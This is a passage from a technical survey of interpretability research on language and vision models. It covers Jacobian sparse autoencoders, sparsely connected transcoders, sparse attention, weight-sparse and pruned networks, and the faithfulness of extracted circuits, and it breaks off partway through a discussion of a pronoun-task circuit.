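Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. In layer 15 of the largest model, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer Jacobian entries above small thresholds such as 0.01 than ordinary SAEs did. Among pairs of latents that were ever active together, the median pair had an average derivative with a magnitude of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.4.

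The best setting for this model was about λ = 0.5, where the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than ordinary SAEs' reconstructions did. In the smaller models, quality fell for λ above 1, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues don't know why. The latents' interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

A penalty on the size of derivatives could shrink all of them, which would also leave fewer above a fixed threshold. For example, halving every entry in (4, 1, 1, 1) reduces the sum from 7 to 3.5 and the largest entry from 4 to 2. Setting the three small entries to zero instead reduces the sum to 4 but leaves the largest at 4. Farnik and colleagues distinguished these two effects by comparing measures that depend on all entries with measures that depend mostly on the largest. The Jacobians had shrunk slightly, but most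 of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

### The network's sparsity or the SAE's?

Descriptions of ordinary SAE latents can score as well on random networks as on trained ones, so Farnik and colleagues repeated their experiment on transformers with re-initialised weights. The trained networks had substantially sparser Jacobians than the random ones, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty improved sparsity by a larger factor in the trained networks.

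Training must have changed the network in a way that makes sparse Jacobians easier to find. Without the penalty, though, the difference in Jacobian sparsity between trained and random networks was fairly small. The network limits how sparse the connections can be, and the penalty selects latents that get close to that limit.

That doesn't make the selected latents the ones the network uses. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix M. If the input is a sum of a few directions dᵢ, the output is the same sum with each dᵢ replaced by Mdᵢ. An output SAE that learned the directions Mdᵢ would copy the input SAE's latents, so each input latent would affect roughly one output latent. This holds for any M that keeps the directions distinct, including a random one, and for any set of input latents that reconstructs the input, whether or not the network uses them.

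One of the strongest pairs in Pythia-410m looks like such a copy, since both latents are active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't". A sparse connection between them may only mean that the layer passed the information through. But real layers aren't linear, and if copying explained everything, random networks should have done about as well as trained ones, unless trained layers are easier to copy through.

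### Large changes and the selection of latents

Because a derivative describes only small changes, Farnik and colleagues tested the Jacobian on large ones. They subtracted 1 from an active input latent (the median activation was 2.5) and compared the change in each active output latent with the Jacobian's prediction. The prediction was nearly exact for 97.7% of 10 million input-output pairs.

They also traced how an output latent varies as a single input latent moves through its usual range. Of 10,000 such functions, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% were neither. Straight lines were more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, so the penalty also makes the Jacobian a better measure.

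Most of the wrong predictions came from functions with jumps, which occur because the SAE keeps only the k largest latents. In these functions, the derivative was near zero, but subtracting 1 moved the input past the threshold and switched the output latent off.

Suppose k is 2 and the candidate latents have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so the SAE keeps the first two. If a change upstream raises the third score by 0.2, the SAE keeps the first and third. The second latent falls from 3 to 0, and the third rises from 0 to 3.1. A Jacobian that assumes the selection stays the same predicts no change in any of the three.

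Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one active latent to zero at a time in five public pairs of SAEs on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. This changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. In one pair, predictions from derivatives with a fixed selection had a median relative error of 0.74, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. Using the same derivatives to update every score and then selecting the top latents again cut the error to 0.12.

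These figures are more consistent with the 97.7% than they seem. With 32 active output latents, a 2.3% failure rate means about 0.7 wrong predictions for each input latent changed. Farnik and colleagues also counted only output latents that were already active, so their figure excludes latents that the change switches on. But the experiments aren't directly comparable, because Li's SAEs span a whole transformer block and setting a latent to zero is often a larger change than subtracting 1.

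The top-k selection rule creates many of these interactions. In a pair of SAEs that used ReLU instead, latents crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change, and the fixed-selection error was 0.08. With the top-k rule, the latents that switched on or off implied a change in the model's activations 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. A change in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancelled the excess.

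Li also put the predicted latents back into the model to test how well they predicted its preference for the correct verb form, as in "the keys are". The more accurate latent predictions had an average error of 0.285, which was worse than the fixed selection (0.146) and even worse than predicting no change (0.237). The local Jacobian was therefore more useful for this purpose, although it missed most of what happened to the latents.

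### Testing connections by removing them

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested Jacobian SAEs by ablation instead. It ranked the connections between two SAEs by strength and kept only the n strongest. When computing each output latent, it set to zero the input latents whose connections to that output had been removed. It then measured how much the model's predictions changed, and repeated this for many values of n. The score is the area under the curve of this change against n, so a lower score means that fewer connections are enough to preserve the predictions.

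Their model was a tiny transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The table compares Jacobian SAEs with ordinary top-k SAEs.

| Feed-forward layer | Score with Jacobian SAEs |
|---|---|
| First | 602% worse |
| Second | 24.5% better |
| Third | 9.6% better |
| Fourth | 14.1% worse |
| All four together | 8.5% better |

The first-layer result matters less than it seems, because the score there was tiny with either method. Fillingham and colleagues suspect the penalty was badly tuned. The overall gain is still modest compared with the large drop in Jacobian entries on Pythia.

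Besides the much smaller model, one likely reason is that the Jacobian penalty rewards having few connections on each token, even if they differ from token to token, while the ablation test keeps the same n connections for all text. The score also includes reconstruction error, which the Jacobian penalty makes slightly worse.

Fillingham and colleagues also tried to reduce connections without a penalty. In their Staircase SAEs, each layer's SAE can use all the latents of earlier layers and a new set of its own. A feature that passes unchanged through several layers can then keep the same latent instead of getting a new one in each layer.

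Whether this makes interactions sparser depends on whether the score is absolute (the area under the curve) or relative (that area divided by the number of possible connections). Lower is sparser for both. Across the last transformer block, the absolute score was 2.3 times as large as with ordinary SAEs, but the relative score fell by 89% because the larger dictionaries allow 20 times as many connections there. Over all four blocks, the relative score improved by 63% while the absolute score got 29% worse. In GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, the relative score improved by 39%. Fillingham and colleagues prefer the relative score but note that either can mislead, since adding inactive latents improves the relative score and a small, densely connected dictionary can do well on the absolute one.

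Jacobian SAEs remain limited to feed-forward layers. The original version handles one layer at a time and doesn't cover the gated layers that most recent language models use, though Farnik and colleagues expect it to be easy to extend to them. Fillingham and colleagues extended the formula to include the residual connection around the layer. To keep the computation manageable, they had to replace LayerNorm, which mixes all the entries of its input, with a function that acts on each entry separately. They could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, which also contain attention.

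### One set of connections for all inputs

If a basketball feature responds to 500 players, a Jacobian SAE can give it one strong connection on each token but 500 over all text. Drori (2025), in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, looks for a stricter kind of sparsity, in which two latents are connected either on every input or on none. Drori starts from the premise that a latent in a standard SAE is usually slightly sensitive to many earlier latents, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

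The method builds a replacement for the model out of cross-layer transcoders and SAEs for the attention layers. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one feed-forward layer and helps reproduce the output of that layer and all later ones. Each virtual weight between two latents is multiplied by a mask entry, which is 0 or 1:

later latent = σ(sum of mask × virtual weight × earlier latent)

Each mask entry is 0 or 1. Training can't adjust such a value gradually, so it adjusts a number between 0 and 1 behind each entry and rounds it at 0.5. The loss has four terms. The first rewards accurate reconstruction when the latents are computed from the model's real activations, and the second does the same when they are computed only from the masked contributions of earlier latents. The third keeps these two versions close, and the fourth penalises open mask entries.

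*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* ranks virtual weights after training and removes the least effective. In Drori's method, the latents can instead adapt to having few connections during training. Its mask should also remove interference weights between latents that are never active together.

In experiments on Pythia-70m, the reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed high. Errors build up from layer to layer even with every connection open. Many latents also died during training, meaning they were never active on about a million test tokens. A similar number died in the ordinary transcoders Drori trained for comparison, so the mask was probably not the main cause. Even more latents were dead when the mask was in use, however.

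Drori examined a version with about 100 connections per latent. Many latents had clear meanings. One responded to capitalised words after "of", for example, but it had 169 incoming connections. Drori doubts that these connections give much more insight than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs, and expects a clear gain only below about 20 connections per latent. One obstacle is that SAEs often learn narrow features. A later latent that responds to animals may need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" because no earlier latent stands for "animal".

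The masked model is exactly sparse in the connections the mask covers, but it isn't the original model. It takes its attention patterns from the original, and every latent also receives a dense contribution from the original input embeddings. Drori warns that a sparse replacement could reproduce the right activations by a different mechanism. The term that keeps the masked and unmasked versions close is meant to prevent this, but the reconstruction error is too large to tell from the results whether it does.

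### Making attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain the language model itself. In attention, each token takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, and ordinary attention gives each of these tokens at least a tiny weight. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each pair of tokens in each attention head. The gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where qᵢ and kⱼ are the vectors the head already uses to compute how much token i attends to token j, and σ here turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate is closed, no information passes between that pair.

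Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Token connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 processed 64-token texts. Each text has 2,080 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier one, so a head that uses 0.22% of them uses only about five. The loss in the first column is for the original model, without the extra training. A dense model given the same extra training might have reached a lower loss, so sparsity could raise the loss somewhat more than the table suggests.

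The sparsity here is in the interactions between token positions on a single input. The method doesn't require any weight to be zero, and different texts open different gates.

Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits by taking a prompt that the model answers correctly, swapping in activations from a similar prompt that leads to a wrong answer, and ranking the parts of the model by how much the answer changed. They counted how many of the top-ranked parts they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For a task that requires copying a letter sequence, the circuit in GPT-2 had 61 attention heads before the extra training and 9 afterwards. Across all tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges after the extra training.

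The circuits have fewer edges partly because the model uses only 0.22% of its token connections, which leaves few for a circuit to include. The drop in the number of heads is more informative, because the penalty counts token pairs and the remaining pairs could still have been spread over all the heads.

Sparser attention also makes feature graphs easier to explain. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and asked which attention heads carry one feature's influence on another. Accounting for 90% of an average connection took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer token pairs in the sparse model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

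These circuits are largely specific to the sparse model. On two tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important heads in sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. Within individual heads, only 5% to 10% of the active token connections matched the strongest ones in the original head, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the extra training reorganises the computation, as they intended, instead of just removing unimportant parts. Researchers can therefore use a circuit found in sparse GPT-2 to decide where to look in the original, but they would have to test it there again.

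## Do networks with sparse weights have simpler circuits?

Draye and colleagues made a trained model's attention sparse, whereas Gao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with almost all their weights at zero. On 20 small programming tasks, circuits in these transformers have about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predict text equally well. But in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed up to 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and found that the circuits had no fewer units than before.

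### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues train models similar to GPT-2 on Python code alone. In each training step, the optimiser updates every weight, and the training program then sets all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. Keeping half of (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02), for example, gives (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to displace another. The network starts dense, and its number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training.

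The sparsity rule covers biases and token embeddings as well as the layers. The one exception is a dense table that adds a fixed score to each possible next token based only on the current token. Without this table, the few nonzero weights in the rest of the network would have to store how often each token follows another.

### Finding the circuit for a task

In each of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quote. In another, it follows a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

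A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or one entry of the residual stream at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one entry and writes one entry therefore forms, with those entries, a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give each node an on/off mask and ablate the nodes whose masks are off. Training adjusts a number that determines each mask, as with Drori's masks for connections. It minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. The circuit uses the same nodes for every token of every prompt in the task, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

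The standard target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. At this and other targets, the smallest circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues instead ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary by these tests, although they may not work exactly as the full model does.

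### How the model closes a string

The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes four steps:

1. The embeddings record an opening single quote in one entry of the residual stream and an opening double quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these entries. One neuron is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.
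3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
4. A positive copy raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative copy raises that of the single quote.

The third step can skip the text in between because attention gives each earlier token a share proportional to eˢ, where s is the token's score. In a made-up example where the opening quote scores 8 and 100 other tokens score 0, the quote's share is 2,981 / (2,981 + 100), or 97%. If the type signal is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 on all other tokens, the head outputs 0.97 for a double quote and −0.97 for a single one.

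The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think one could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance, because there are so few edges to check. They are less hopeful about their other examples. The main channels in a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

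The bracket circuit gives better evidence of understanding, though, because it led to a prediction about new inputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

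### Sparse weights or sparse activations?

In these models, Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each node location, and the residual stream became sparser on its own as the weights did. The smaller circuits could therefore come from sparse weights, sparse activations, or both.

Experiments in the paper's appendix vary one property while holding the others constant:

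- With fewer nonzero weights, circuits shrink but the model predicts text less well.
- With a larger network and the same number of nonzero weights, circuits shrink and predictions improve.
- With sparser activations, results improve at first. Beyond some point, the model offers a worse combination of circuit size and prediction than less sparse alternatives.

Weight sparsity therefore has an effect beyond that of the activation sparsity the researchers imposed. But they couldn't hold constant the activation sparsity that arose on its own in the residual stream, so part of the effect may still be due to sparser activations.

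Weight sparsity and activation sparsity also seem to partly substitute for each other. With sparse weights, more units could be active at once before individual units began to respond to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues suggest that running only a few experts per input might similarly allow more nonzero weights.

Fewer nonzero weights didn't help on every measure. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing each node in a circuit with a switch that has only two values. If the circuit still works, a person can describe each node by when it is on, without explaining its exact strength. The results were noisy, but for a network of a given size, the replacement generally worked better with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

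### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that when zeros are scattered, the calculations mostly can't use the chip's units for dense matrices. On an Nvidia H100, those units do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also takes extra compute because the program has to calculate updates for the zero weights too, to decide which should become nonzero again.

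Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. Instead, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the activation that records the type of quote in the sparse model, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary.

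### Pruning a trained network

Pruning produces sparse weights with much less compute, but earlier studies had mixed results on whether it makes networks easier to understand. Zhang cites a 2019 study by Frankle and Bau that found single units in pruned image classifiers no easier to interpret. In 2021, Filan and colleagues tested whether the weights fall into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Pruning made simple feed-forward networks more modular in this sense than shuffled copies of themselves, but it didn't do so for small convolutional networks.

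Zhang tested whole circuits in DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by its typical input activation, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. After removing 70% or 90% of the weights, Zhang briefly retrained the rest on either the correct labels or the original model's predictions. The models retrained on labels had an accuracy of 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%, compared with 83.7% for the original.

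A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decisions about one class, such as whether a photograph shows an American alligator. Zhang finds these circuits with masks, much as Gao and colleagues do, but takes three precautions so that circuits from different models can be compared.

Retraining alone can change a network, so as a control, Zhang also retrained a dense copy in the same way.

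A circuit can also be small because it reproduces its model badly. Zhang therefore trimmed the circuits for each class until they matched their own models equally well, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For example, if a circuit agrees with its model on 85% of images and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. The average target was 0.69.

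The last precaution is to limit LayerNorm's rescaling of activations, which can make up for missing nodes. As in the earlier RMSNorm example, removing one entry makes the others larger, so the remaining nodes have more influence than they had in the full model. Zhang's "clamp" prevents this by making LayerNorm divide by at least as much as it did in the full model. Without the clamp, the dense model's circuits lost much more fidelity than those of the 90%-pruned models, which made the pruned circuits look smaller by comparison.

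### Modular weights but no fewer nodes

The table gives results for the models that Zhang retrained on labels.

| | Original dense | Retrained dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of weights, compared with shuffled copies | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in an average class circuit | 15.0% | about 0.24 points above the original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |
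| How well single neurons separate a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| How well SAE features separate a class | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not compared |

Pruning clearly made the weights more modular, and much of the increase comes from which weights it removed. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in the same places, the figure for the 70%-pruned model was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

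Class circuits in the pruned models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the dense model, which is roughly the reduction expected from removing weights everywhere. In the dense model, a circuit contains 22.8% of the weights. At 90% pruning, it contains a similar share of the remaining tenth, 24.9%, which is 2.5% of the original number.

Circuits in the pruned models, including those retrained on the original model's predictions, contained slightly more of the network's nodes, at 15.6% to 15.9% compared with 15.0% in the dense model. The network has 74,160 nodes, so an average circuit in the dense model contains about 11,000. Retraining alone accounts for some of the increase, but at 70% sparsity pruning added another 0.58 percentage points. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many of their nodes after pruning as before.

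Zhang's evidence that pruning didn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarged them, because pruned models are fragile. After Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average activations, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models about half, and the 90%-pruned models almost none. Circuit extraction replaces nodes in the same way, so a fragile model may need a larger circuit just to withstand these replacements. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages, one 70%-pruned model still had larger circuits, but a 90%-pruned model showed no clear difference from the dense one. None of the alternative settings gave a clear decrease in circuit size.

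Neurons and SAE features didn't become simpler overall either. Neurons separated classes less well in the 70%-pruned model than in the original, but they did slightly worse still in the retrained dense model, so retraining did the damage and pruning reversed a little of it. SAE features responded to slightly fewer classes than in the original model, but they also separated classes less well.

To check that the circuits matter for their classes, Zhang pruned the model without retraining it, then restored some of the lost weights. Restoring weights inside a class's dense circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number from random nodes or other classes' circuits undid at most 42%. For the alligator class, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

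### Counting edges and counting nodes

Gao and colleagues measure circuits in edges and Zhang measures them in nodes, which explains part of their disagreement. If each of 100 nodes connects to the same 100 others, there are 10,000 edges. Removing 90% of them at random leaves 1,000 edges but still all 200 nodes. Zhang's pruned models also have much smaller circuits when measured in edges.

Zhang therefore also measured the share of the remaining weights that a circuit uses, and it didn't fall. The same question applies to the 16-fold result. If the dense model had 16 times as many nonzero weights as the sparse one, circuits would take up the same share of both networks. A larger difference in circuit size than in total weights would be better evidence that sparse training concentrates each task in one place.

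Zhang prefers to count nodes because they are the units a reader has to interpret. But what a node does depends on its connections, and a neuron with four inputs is easier to understand than one with thousands. The string-closing circuit is readable because it has few nodes and few connections. It makes sense to report both counts, because weight sparsity can lower the edge count automatically, and the node count doesn't reflect the benefit of having fewer connections to trace.

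### Sparse training, pruning and new units

The choice of what to count probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Gao and colleagues found circuits with a handful of nodes, while Zhang's have thousands. Zhang argues that sparse training can organise a computation around the available connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that formed without that limit. The pruning rules rank weights without regard to class, so they don't favour separate circuits for separate classes.

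That seems plausible, though both procedures start from a dense network and remove the smallest weights. Gao and colleagues remove them gradually over half of training, and connections can come back. Zhang removes them after training, fixes the pattern of zeros, and retrains for two passes through the images.

Other differences could matter as much. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep 1 weight in 1,000, while Zhang's keep at least 1 in 10. Gao and colleagues also make their networks wider, which led to smaller circuits and better prediction in their experiments, while Zhang's stay the same width. And choosing between two quotation marks is a much simpler task than recognising an alligator among 1,000 classes, so even an ideal vision circuit would probably need more nodes. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch, which would hold the architecture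 and the task constant.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get circuits with fewer edges without sparse training. The method approximates a weight matrix W from a trained dense model by a product AB of two sparse matrices, which creates a new set of units between the inputs and the outputs. A unit that reads 10 inputs and writes to 10 outputs has 20 edges but contributes to 100 entries of W. Pruning can't save edges this way, because it keeps the original units and only deletes connections between them.

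In their main experiment, they replaced one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Small and looked for circuits on four language tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name. Their circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders with a similar effect on the model's predictions. Fitting the two sparse matrices took about 16,000 tokens of text, compared with about 2 million for the transcoders.

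Here too, much of the advantage depends on counting edges. The original matrix is 3,072 by 768, so each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges. In the sparser version of their method, a unit has 768 on average. To preserve performance on one task, comparing years, this version needed 12,303 edges and a transcoder needed 184,320, a 15-fold difference. The transcoder's edges belong to 48 features. If the new units in the circuit had the average number of edges, there were about 16 of them. The 15-fold gain would then consist of 3 times fewer units and 5 times fewer edges per unit. (This sparser version also reproduced the model's predictions slightly less well than the transcoder did.)

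Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations of the same matrix into dense factors. Both needed more edges than the sparse factorisation, which shows that the sparsity of the factors matters, not only the added units. The difference in the number of units was smaller and less consistent, and the dense factorisations were competitive on one task and on the easier targets of another. When the researchers replaced a whole feed-forward layer instead of one matrix, results against transcoders were also mixed.

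They then replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned the nonzero entries, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. With equal numbers of nonzero weights, the two models predicted text about equally well. Their circuits were similarly complex on two of the four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits did little or no harm, so the circuit-finding method had failed to find what that model depended on. The sparse-trained model kept about 32% of its weights and had no limit on its activations, so this comparison doesn't test the extreme sparsity that Gao and colleagues use.

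### What a single weight does

A circuit explains what a group of weights does for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests single nonzero weights on all kinds of text a model normally sees.

They set one weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight in the code model, the function returns true if the current token is "import" or "from".

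To score a function, they first keep the weight only on tokens where the function is true, then only on tokens where it is false. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If keeping the weight only where the function is true gives a loss of 2.001, those tokens recover 90% of the effect. If keeping it only where the function is false gives 2.009, those tokens recover 10%. The score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100% minus the second. Both are 90% here, so the score is 90%. A function that picked 40% of tokens at random would score about 40%.

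A weight passes if its best function scores at least 75% and is true on no more than half of the tokens. The function may fit only the passages it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also score it on new text. Their strictest figure, the robust rate, counts only weights whose function has a reliably high average score over ten new samples.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Robust rate |
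|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models, both trained by Drori, give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The share of nonzero weights that are interpretable is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. The code model's higher rate may be partly due to its training data, since Python has rigid patterns that short functions can describe.

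Measurement noise could explain part of the gap between sparse and dense models. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so the noise can be larger than the effect. In Pythia-70m, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text sample, compared with 10% to 15% in the sparse models. However, sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

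Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so counting them would make the great majority of a sparse model's parameters interpretable. This measure isn't very informative, since a network with only zero weights would score 100%. Among the nonzero weights in the best model, 85% still have no robust explanation.

Some of those weights may have a clear role that the functions can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters only inside an open string. When the functions could use only the current token, the best score for this weight was −0.98, because a quote mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

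## Does a small circuit show that the model computes sparsely?

Gao and colleagues' 12-node circuit for closing a string still works when they freeze every other node in the model at its average activation, so those 12 nodes are enough for the task under that kind of ablation. This doesn't show that the full model uses only those nodes to close a string, or that its connections are sparse overall. In 2026, researchers found small, readable circuits that work differently from the model they came from. They also found circuits of about 200 neurons in a model with dense weights.

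### What a circuit test measures

To test a circuit, researchers choose a measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, then calculate

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

They also calculate completeness, which is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left in place. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.4 with everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

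Both scores depend on what replaces the ablated activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that minimizes the loss, which gives smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation. Activation patching, another common method, uses activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores too easy to get. When their model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching therefore leaves the name in place, and the circuit can omit the nodes that copy it.

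Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. It requires a circuit to keep working when an irrelevant node takes any value it has on ordinary text, not only its average. They found this test much harder to satisfy, though they think mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.

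A circuit's measured performance also depends on whether researchers remove nodes or edges. One circuit in GPT-2 handles indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit accounts for 87% of the logit difference between the two names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* points out that this figure comes from ablating the attention heads outside the circuit. Connections between the remaining heads stayed in place even if they weren't part of the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's nodes, instead of only the selected edges, can raise its measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

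Even a perfectly faithful circuit covers only one task. Sparse circuits for many tasks can together form a dense network, and so can sparse attribution graphs for many prompts.

### Circuits that work differently from the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained three weight-sparse transformers and a dense one on simple stories, closely following Gao and colleagues' recipe. Their main result mostly replicated. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

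Drori then altered one of the pronoun tasks to make it nonsensical. Normally, "when rita went to the woods," continues with "she", and the same sentence about Leo continues with "he". In the altered version, the right answer is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task at a similar loss.

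The difference in size is somewhat reassuring. But if pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn, a circuit's low loss isn't good evidence that the full model works the same way. The model probably already represents the gender of names, so pruning only had to find nodes that happen to link that representation to two other words.

One circuit for the real pronoun task is missing an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the nodes the head copies from are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the full model does locate it.

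Some nodes also respond to different inputs after pruning. One is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. It may still separate the two groups equally well, because pruning may have only shifted its activations by a constant. For example, if its activations are 1 for male names and 0 for female names, removing an input that adds 1 on every name changes them to 0 and −1.

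Two other nodes changed more fundamentally. In a circuit for sentences with two names, one node's activation on the last token indicates the gender of the first name, but in the full model that activation doesn't depend on the first name. The other node detects questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar effect when pruning GPT-2 to reduce its size. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons left all 26 attention heads of the IOI circuit intact, but the heads that normally promote the right name now suppressed it, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. A node's role depends on its inputs, so it can change even when pruning leaves the node in place.

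### One task, two rules

Drori's clearest test uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name's gender. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by giving the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. This rule always gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender.

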